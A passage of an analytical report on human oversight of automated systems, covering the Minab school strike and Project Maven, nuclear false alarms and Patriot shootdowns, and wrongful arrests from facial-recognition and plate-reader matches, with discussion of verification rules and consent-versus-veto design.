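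The case against Maven is weaker still because planners could have copied the building from an old list by hand. But they would have worked more slowly and chosen fewer targets for the first day, and might have left a low-priority building for later. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. His description fits the reports about Minab better than the claim that AI caused the strike or the claim that it played no part.

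### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that places such as schools are civilian.

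An entry on a target list cannot satisfy this duty. It records what someone concluded earlier, perhaps for a different plan, and the building's use may have changed since. The duty falls on the people attacking now and covers what they can find out now. Repeated revalidation doesn't help if each reviewer consults the same entry, because the reviews add no new evidence.

According to The Decoder, US doctrine makes vetting the intelligence behind a target optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting.

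Commanders have a serious defence. Legally, their decisions are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. They apparently never saw the 2019 note. They may also have had good military reasons to strike quickly, before Iran could disperse its forces or fire its missiles, and to assign scarce analysts to the launchers first.

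That defence applies to the note much better than to the warnings. A commander who is notified that intelligence needs re-vetting knows that a doubt exists and what would resolve it. This target was also less urgent than most, because a naval building, unlike a missile launcher, would not move. If analysts could not check it in time, commanders could have left it off the first day's list with little military disadvantage. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The later reports of bypassed warnings strengthen that conclusion, if they are accurate.

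### One target every 86 seconds

O'Connor writes that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure is the average interval between targets struck and doesn't measure how long anyone had to check each one.

Review can start long before a strike, and many people can do it at once. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. As an invented example, 50 analysts working ten hours a day for the two weeks before the war would have 7,000 hours, or seven hours for each of 1,000 targets. If they had to review 10,000 candidates to find those 1,000, they would have 42 minutes for each candidate, which is still enough time to look at a satellite image.

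The commander who approves the targets has less time. If one officer approved all 1,000 over five ten-hour days, he would have three minutes for each. He could do little more than judge what his staff gave him, so his approval would be only as reliable as their checks.

People who know the process give better evidence that the checking was hurried. Three of them told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Another said that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. None of them said how much time anyone spent reviewing the school, and only the military's records could show that.

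### The findings the Pentagon has not released

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation as of 26 November 2026. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to it. Cohen's sources said that by early July the military had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the report took so long because the failures went back years.

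In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. President Trump had said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. After the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The delay causes practical problems as well as political ones. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used this information to avoid the same mistake.

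### Maven's early years in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous to civilians overall. Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question using an earlier campaign in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the figures.

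| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 (about nine strikes) to just over 1 in 5 (a little over 30). With so few strikes, chance alone could produce that much of a rise in the share.

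The comparison also does not isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, but a study of this design would probably have missed a modest benefit.

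A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and it may not always know. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets of that night's raids, which numbered more than 85. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85. Without an audit record that links each output to the strike it informed, nobody, including military officers, can measure how the software affects civilians.

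One case shows how Maven could add to the harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not know from that detection who was inside.

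### Using AI to check the intelligence

Some targeting experts want to use more AI to prevent the errors made at Minab. The Decoder describes one proposal to automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, which also suggests a move towards more AI. The reduced Civilian Protection Center is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, according to Turse. It is harder to establish what Central Command has changed, because it has disclosed little about its investigation.

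The independence of such a check depends much more on where its evidence comes from than on whether a person or a program carries it out. A second AI model that reads the same database entry as Maven will identify the same naval building, and the approver may count this as confirmation, as with the "2 sources" in the pickup example. A program that compares the entry with a current satellite image or a public map uses new evidence, and at Minab either comparison would probably have raised a flag. But maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

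The larger difficulty is that commanders can ignore a flag. The databases already contained warnings that Iranian entries needed re-vetting, and commanders reportedly went ahead. A better detector would give them a more specific warning, which is harder to dismiss, but they could bypass that too. To prevent this, engineers could block the software from forwarding a flagged target until a named analyst has recorded what new evidence they looked at. In an emergency, a commander could override the block under his own name and with a written reason. The requirement would slow some strikes and need analysts to do the work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven at its start, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

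## Missile warnings: nuclear launch authority and the Patriot shootdowns

Unlike the commanders who planned the strikes on Iran, officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have only minutes, and a mistaken response could kill millions of people. The nuclear powers have therefore spent decades trying to keep a warning separate from an order. Their computers have given several false alarms, none of which led to a launch. The Patriot air-defence system has a worse record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries whose software had reported incoming missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

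### From the sensors to the president

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after a series of false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that the system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but they are unlikely to appear on radar as a missile in flight.

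Officers assessed the data in up to three telephone conferences. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

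NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, while Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, prepared the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the two jobs apart, because both would take place under extreme pressure and each involves different considerations. They admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

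On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from software that simulated such an attack to test NORAD's computers, and NORAD never established exactly how it had reached the live displays. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents, records that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

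Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. The assistant called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980.

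Checks against other sensors ended the alarm. NORAD officers told Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that it was false. If their account is accurate and the calls were about this alarm, the report reached Brzezinski without NORAD's doubts, much as the pickup's "possible match" lost its caveat.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Its duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

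Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. A duty officer at the Pentagon still convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference procedures included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that the alarm was false.

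Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. The chip cost 46 cents, and in 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, put the cost of the repairs and changes to testing at more than $16 million.

NORAD corrected a basic design flaw simply by removing the missile count from the test message, so a wrong digit could no longer make a line check look like a report of an attack. It also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other posts. Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

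### September 1983: Petrov's judgment

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In the American cases, the error was in the computers, so officers could find it by checking the sensor data, which was correct. In Petrov's case the satellites were wrong, so he had to rely largely on his idea of what a real attack would look like.

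Petrov stopped an error several steps before a launch, though at a time of high US-Soviet tension. The common claim that he prevented a retaliatory strike overstates how close he was to one. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a research project run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, explains that a Soviet warning could trigger only a preliminary command. That command would have made the forces ready to retaliate, but the Soviet plan was to retaliate with whatever survived an attack. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* cites Russia's mission to the UN as saying that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources.

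### What each launch safeguard protects against

Two kinds of sensor and the assessment conferences protect against a mistaken warning. The other well-known safeguards protect only against unauthorised use:

- **Authenticated orders.** The US president proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. The launch order also contains codes, which crews compare with a set locked in their safe.
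- **The two-person rule.** At least two authorised people must be present wherever someone could tamper with or launch a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together. Some software developers now use a similar rule for risky commands.
- **Coded locks.** Nobody can arm a weapon fitted with one unless they have the code, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot use it.

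If a president believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the codes would match, both officers would be expected to turn their keys, and the locks would open. These safeguards confirm that the order is genuine, but they do not check the reasons for it. Launch crews are not asked to judge the warning, and US law does not require a second official to agree with the president.

Officers could act on a warning before anyone had confirmed it, but only to protect their forces. The head of Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to start their engines on his own authority, and the crews could shut them down minutes later. This general approval was defensible because it covered a narrow class of actions that the crews could reverse. However, Soviet officers might have read the American preparations as the start of an attack. When asked in 1980 about such a chain reaction, a US defence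 official said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

### How Patriot came to shoot down two aircraft

Patriot's semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator consents, whereas its automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's guidance when it first deployed the system in the 1980s was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after using it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

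In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the causes. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

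The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They also had advance permission to fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria.

The British inquiry says the crew launched the missile, while Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. If the crew did launch it, they formally consented, but their training and rules gave them little reason to refuse.

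After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They put launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the officer only meant them to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and it killed the pilot, Nathan White. Only standby had been preventing a launch, so the order to end it had the effect of consent to fire, though the officer either did not know this or forgot.

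The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Two of the 11 actual US Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft.

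Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft, but that the Army did not tell crews about this during training.

### Consent and veto

A person who must consent to firing and a person who can only veto it may have the same screen and the same information. If they do nothing, because they are confused, distracted or out of time, the system fires only in the veto case. As an invented example, suppose Patriot's software classifies twelve objects as incoming missiles, but two of them are friendly aircraft. The crew has time to assess only five of the missiles and one of the aircraft, and judges those six correctly. If firing requires consent, the crew engages five missiles, the other five get through, and both aircraft survive. If the system fires unless stopped, it engages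 all ten missiles and one of the aircraft.

A veto, where the system fires unless a person stops it, can be the better choice against a large missile attack when few friendly aircraft are flying. It was a poor choice over Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. US nuclear command requires consent, so no one has permission to launch if the president does nothing.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This restored the safer default, but it does not give a crew the skill to recognise a false target. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed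 from the script. He regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

### Is a few minutes enough?

A president would have little more time than the Patriot crew. By Gates's account, Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In that time a president could hear a short briefing and choose from a few prepared options, but could hardly examine the evidence. Advice might then amount to permission in practice, even if the two remained formally separate. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans came to include the option of launching while under attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that the false alarms could have escalated further if they had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

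Hart and Goldwater disagreed, concluding that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980 because people had evaluated the false data correctly and no one had taken an irrevocable step. Officers well below the president had dismissed the alarm within minutes. But it was easy to dismiss, since the sensors contradicted it and the numbers made no sense. We can infer little from it about what would happen if satellites and radars were wrong at the same time during a crisis.

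A better reply is that a president does not have to decide in those few minutes. Submarines at sea would very probably survive a first strike, so the United States could wait until nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack and still retaliate. The deadline comes mainly from land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos. How well the separation holds in practice therefore depends a lot on whether a president would accept losing those missiles rather than launch on a warning.

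In the 1980s, the Soviet Union dealt with the shortage of time differently, through a system called Perimeter. It allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to launch a retaliatory strike if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the country's leaders. A false warning alone should not have met these conditions. But the leaders would have approved the strike in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which it would be launched.

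### Commitments to human control

In December 2024 the United States adopted its first law on AI in nuclear command, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section states a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. It uses the words "should not", and ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives its title as a "Sense of Congress", a form Congress generally uses to state an opinion. Some of the 2026 bills on military AI would go further by prohibiting certain nuclear uses.

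A month earlier, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links section 1638 to that agreement. The Lima statement was a political commitment with no treaty text or means of verification. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

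These commitments mostly concern the decision to launch. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning, where all three false alarms arose. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment could be more accurate than either sensor, and might well have rejected the satellite reports that Petrov received. But if officers saw only the combined assessment, they could not compare it with the sensors' own data, as their predecessors did with the processed message in June 1980.

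## Police action on facial recognition matches and automated alerts

Police investigating a theft can usually take weeks, whereas a Patriot crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire, so lack of time explains much less of what goes wrong when officers arrest somebody because of a computer match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a theft that someone else had committed 15 months earlier. They held him for 30 hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match.

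### How a possible match became a warrant

In October 2018 someone took about $3,800 worth of goods from a Shinola store in Detroit. A detective sent the Michigan State Police a still from the surveillance video, which showed a large man in a hat with his face badly lit. The state police searched a database that included driver's licence photos, and the software returned the photo from Williams's expired licence. This match was an investigative lead, and it gave detectives a good reason to find out where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

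Police put Williams's photo in a line-up, which the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness for Williams, describes in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023). In July 2019 they showed six photos to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. She kept a still from it in view as she looked at the photos, and she already knew that face recognition had produced a suspect. The lead detective, who knew which photo was Williams's, stayed in the room. The contractor picked Williams after seven minutes.

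The detective then applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, he left out facts that would have shown the magistrate that neither the match nor the line-up was reliable. If so, the magistrate authorised the arrest without being able to assess the real grounds for it. The city later settled the case without admitting liability.

### Why the line-up was not independent

An ordinary line-up tests a suspicion based on other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a car parked near the scene. If that suspicion is wrong, the suspect will resemble the culprit only by chance, so a witness has little more reason to choose him than any of the "fillers", the people in the line-up whom police know to be innocent.

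Face recognition removes the protection a photo lineup gives an innocent suspect. The software searches a huge number of photos for the faces most like the culprit's, so an innocent man it finds is likely to resemble him. In Williams's case, detectives took the other five photos from a saved stock. Witnesses tend to pick the best likeness, and his photo was probably the best of the six. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

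People also often choose wrongly. Kovera cites an experiment in which volunteers compared ten photos with a person standing in front of them. When that person's photo was not among the ten, 37.8 per cent still picked someone. If those errors were spread evenly, each photo would have less than a 4 per cent chance of being picked, but a close lookalike would be picked far more often.

The contractor in Williams's case worked from the same video as the software, so she couldn't add a memory of seeing the thief in person. The line-up was therefore like the "2 sources" in the pickup example, where one record was a copy of the other.

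### How many candidates are correct

Suppose police search a database of one million photos with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. Each search will return about 10 false candidates. If the culprit's photo is in the database half the time, and the software finds it in 90 per cent of those cases, searches will also return an average of 0.45 correct candidates. Only about 4 per cent of candidates are then correct, although the software rejects 99.999 per cent of innocent people.

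A trained examiner can improve on that by discarding candidates of the wrong age or build. But in 55 searches out of 100 the culprit is not among the candidates, so even a perfect examiner who always names somebody would be right in at most 45 per cent of searches.

The more an innocent suspect looks like the culprit, the less a line-up identification raises the odds of guilt. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 70 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 5 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by 14 and raises a 4 per cent chance of guilt to about 39 per cent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 35 per cent of the time, the odds only double, and the chance rises to about 8 per cent. Kovera likewise argues, without these numbers, that even a positive identification doesn't make guilt likely when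 police have little evidence against a suspect beforehand.

### Porcha Woodruff and the five approvals

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023. A defender of the method could blame Williams's case on a badly run line-up, but Woodruff's is harder to explain that way. The facts of her case come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

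In Woodruff's case, the witness was the victim, who had spent hours with the woman police were looking for. A face recognition search returned 73 candidates, from which an analyst chose Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. For the line-up, police used an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff instead of the photo the search had found. The victim picked her, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant.

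Five people each approved a step after the first analyst had chosen Woodruff. Two reviewed the match, and three considered a request that depended heavily on the line-up. Police had another lead. Two days before the detective requested the warrant, they showed an image of the suspected accomplice to the man they had caught driving the stolen car, who gave a name for her and said he was friends with her on Facebook.

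The detective realised immediately that Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, could not be the woman in the video, but said she could not "just disregard the warrant". The magistrate at the hearing that day said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff left the detention centre that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood until 7 March, weeks after the detective who had requested the warrant knew that its grounds were wrong.

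In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that she called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal. If the ruling stands, a match followed by an eyewitness picking the suspect from a line-up can be enough to defeat a false arrest claim, even if the two pieces of evidence are not independent.

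### The 2024 settlement

Detroit now requires more of its officers than Levy's ruling does. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The new rules are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028.

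Officers may request a search only for serious violent crimes and the gravest kind of home invasion, so a theft like the one at Shinola would no longer qualify. If the search yields a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must sign it. The rules then apply separately to the line-up and to the arrest:

- Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. The match does not count.
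- The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and officers may not mention face recognition. An officer who does not know which photo is the suspect's shows the photos one at a time, and none of them may come from the search.
- A match plus a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Officers need further independent, reliable evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.

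Detectives must also attach the lead report to any warrant request that names the person, so the magistrate now sees it even if the detective would prefer to leave it out. The report lists anything that might have made the match less reliable, such as poor light, and any changes analysts made to the image. It also gives the number of other photos of the same person in the database. If the database holds five photos of a man and the search returned only one, its failure to return the other four is evidence against the match.

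These rules are unusually good because they cover the line-up as well as the arrest. Their weak point is that the directive illustrates the word "independent" but does not define it. Its examples of other investigative methods include eyewitness testimony, and the form on which detectives record further evidence has a box for "witness statements". A careless officer could tick that box for someone who had only recognised the suspect's photo.

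### What is known about compliance

Facial recognition searches by Detroit police fell from 102 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, according to the department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). The local news site BridgeDetroit reports nine searches in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the stricter policy.

Detroit police had only one face recognition lead in a year, so they have had few chances to repeat the mistake, but the figures don't show whether officers followed the rules in that case. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match between 2017 and August 2023. A spokesperson said in spring 2026 that the department had completed the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary.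 The findings matter to anyone convicted after a match and a line-up, because the department must notify prosecutors of arrests made without independent supporting evidence.

In another Detroit case, LaDonna Crutchfield alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that face recognition had led to her arrest. Police denied using it, and the assistant chief told Michigan Public (2025) that she became a person of interest because of a number plate seen at the crime scene. An outsider can't settle such a dispute without records that defendants can obtain.

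### Wrongful arrests elsewhere

Most of the cases that reached the courts in 2025 and 2026 involve police forces outside Detroit, and several involve arrests from earlier years. By spring 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false match. The true number may be higher because many defendants may never learn that police ran a search.

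According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025 after a facial recognition error. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. In 2024, police obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon over an attempt to lure a child at a Florida restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that they had only a possible match from grainy photos and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up.

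The ACLU of Florida also says that officers left important facts out of the warrant application. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon said he had never been to the town. Police had searched a number-plate database for his car and found no sign of it nearby. That result was one of the few pieces of evidence in the case that did not depend on his face, although a missing record doesn't prove that he was elsewhere.

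Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky also depended on what the detective told the court. Police arrested Osorio in 2024 for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

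Meredith's ruling and Levy's are compatible because Osorio alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, while the detective in Woodruff's case also had a victim who said he was sure. Following every match with a line-up is therefore an obvious way for police to meet the legal standard.

Osorio's complaint says the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that an arrest based on a match needed corroboration and that he had none when he arrested Jason Killinger. The ACLU of Maryland argues from such experience that warnings have not worked. Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and the group wants the state police to specify that a line-up after a match does not qualify.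 That change would probably do more good than another warning, because officers would know which evidence to look for.

### An unverified number-plate alert

Number plate matches are much easier to check. Late one night in 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and reported the car as stolen. A sergeant stopped her without reading the plate himself. Several officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed her, forced her to her knees and detained her for up to twenty minutes, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014). They released her after running her actual plate number through their records.

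A lower court had ruled for the police without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling, leaving a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful. The digital rights group EFF read the opinion as notice to police that an unverified alert is not enough to pull someone over.

Detroit's policy requires officers to check that the camera read the plate correctly and to confirm the car's status in the state's police database before they engage with a vehicle. Both checks are needed because a misread plate number may belong to a car that really is stolen, and a correctly read plate may belong to a car that its owner has already recovered. In Green's case, the first check required only that an officer look at the back of her car.

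Police generally need less evidence for a brief stop than for an arrest, so a plate-reader alert can reasonably count for more in deciding on a stop than a face match does in deciding on an arrest. But the level of force should reflect how uncertain the alert is. An officer who cannot read the plate in traffic could follow the car, or make an ordinary stop and read it then.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

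In October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet in his pocket. The school's gun-detection software, Omnilert, flagged him as possibly armed. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education found no bias in the system and concluded that his hand movement, rather than the packet, had triggered the alert.

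Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review each of the software's alerts. They notify the police if they validate an alert, and nothing more should happen if they cancel it. This review is essential because the system monitors more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced just one false alert every two years, staff would have to dismiss nearly ten a day.

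The reviewers apparently caught the error. According to the news aggregator Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and staff cancelled it by 7:06. The principal still reported it at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. CNN's Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, also write that safety officials had quickly established there was no weapon.

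If that timeline is right, the confrontation happened partly because the alert reached someone who could call the police without the reviewers' consent. Neither the software's mistake nor automation bias among the reviewers was enough to cause it. The school system has promised annual retraining and clearer steps for principals after hours. It could also send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and police dispatchers could ask whether the reviewers had validated the alert. One argument for letting principals call the police directly is that a real gunman may not leave time for a review. A principal who has seen a gun should certainly call, but one who has seen only the alert has no evidence beyond what the reviewers have already rejected.

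### Mobile Fortify

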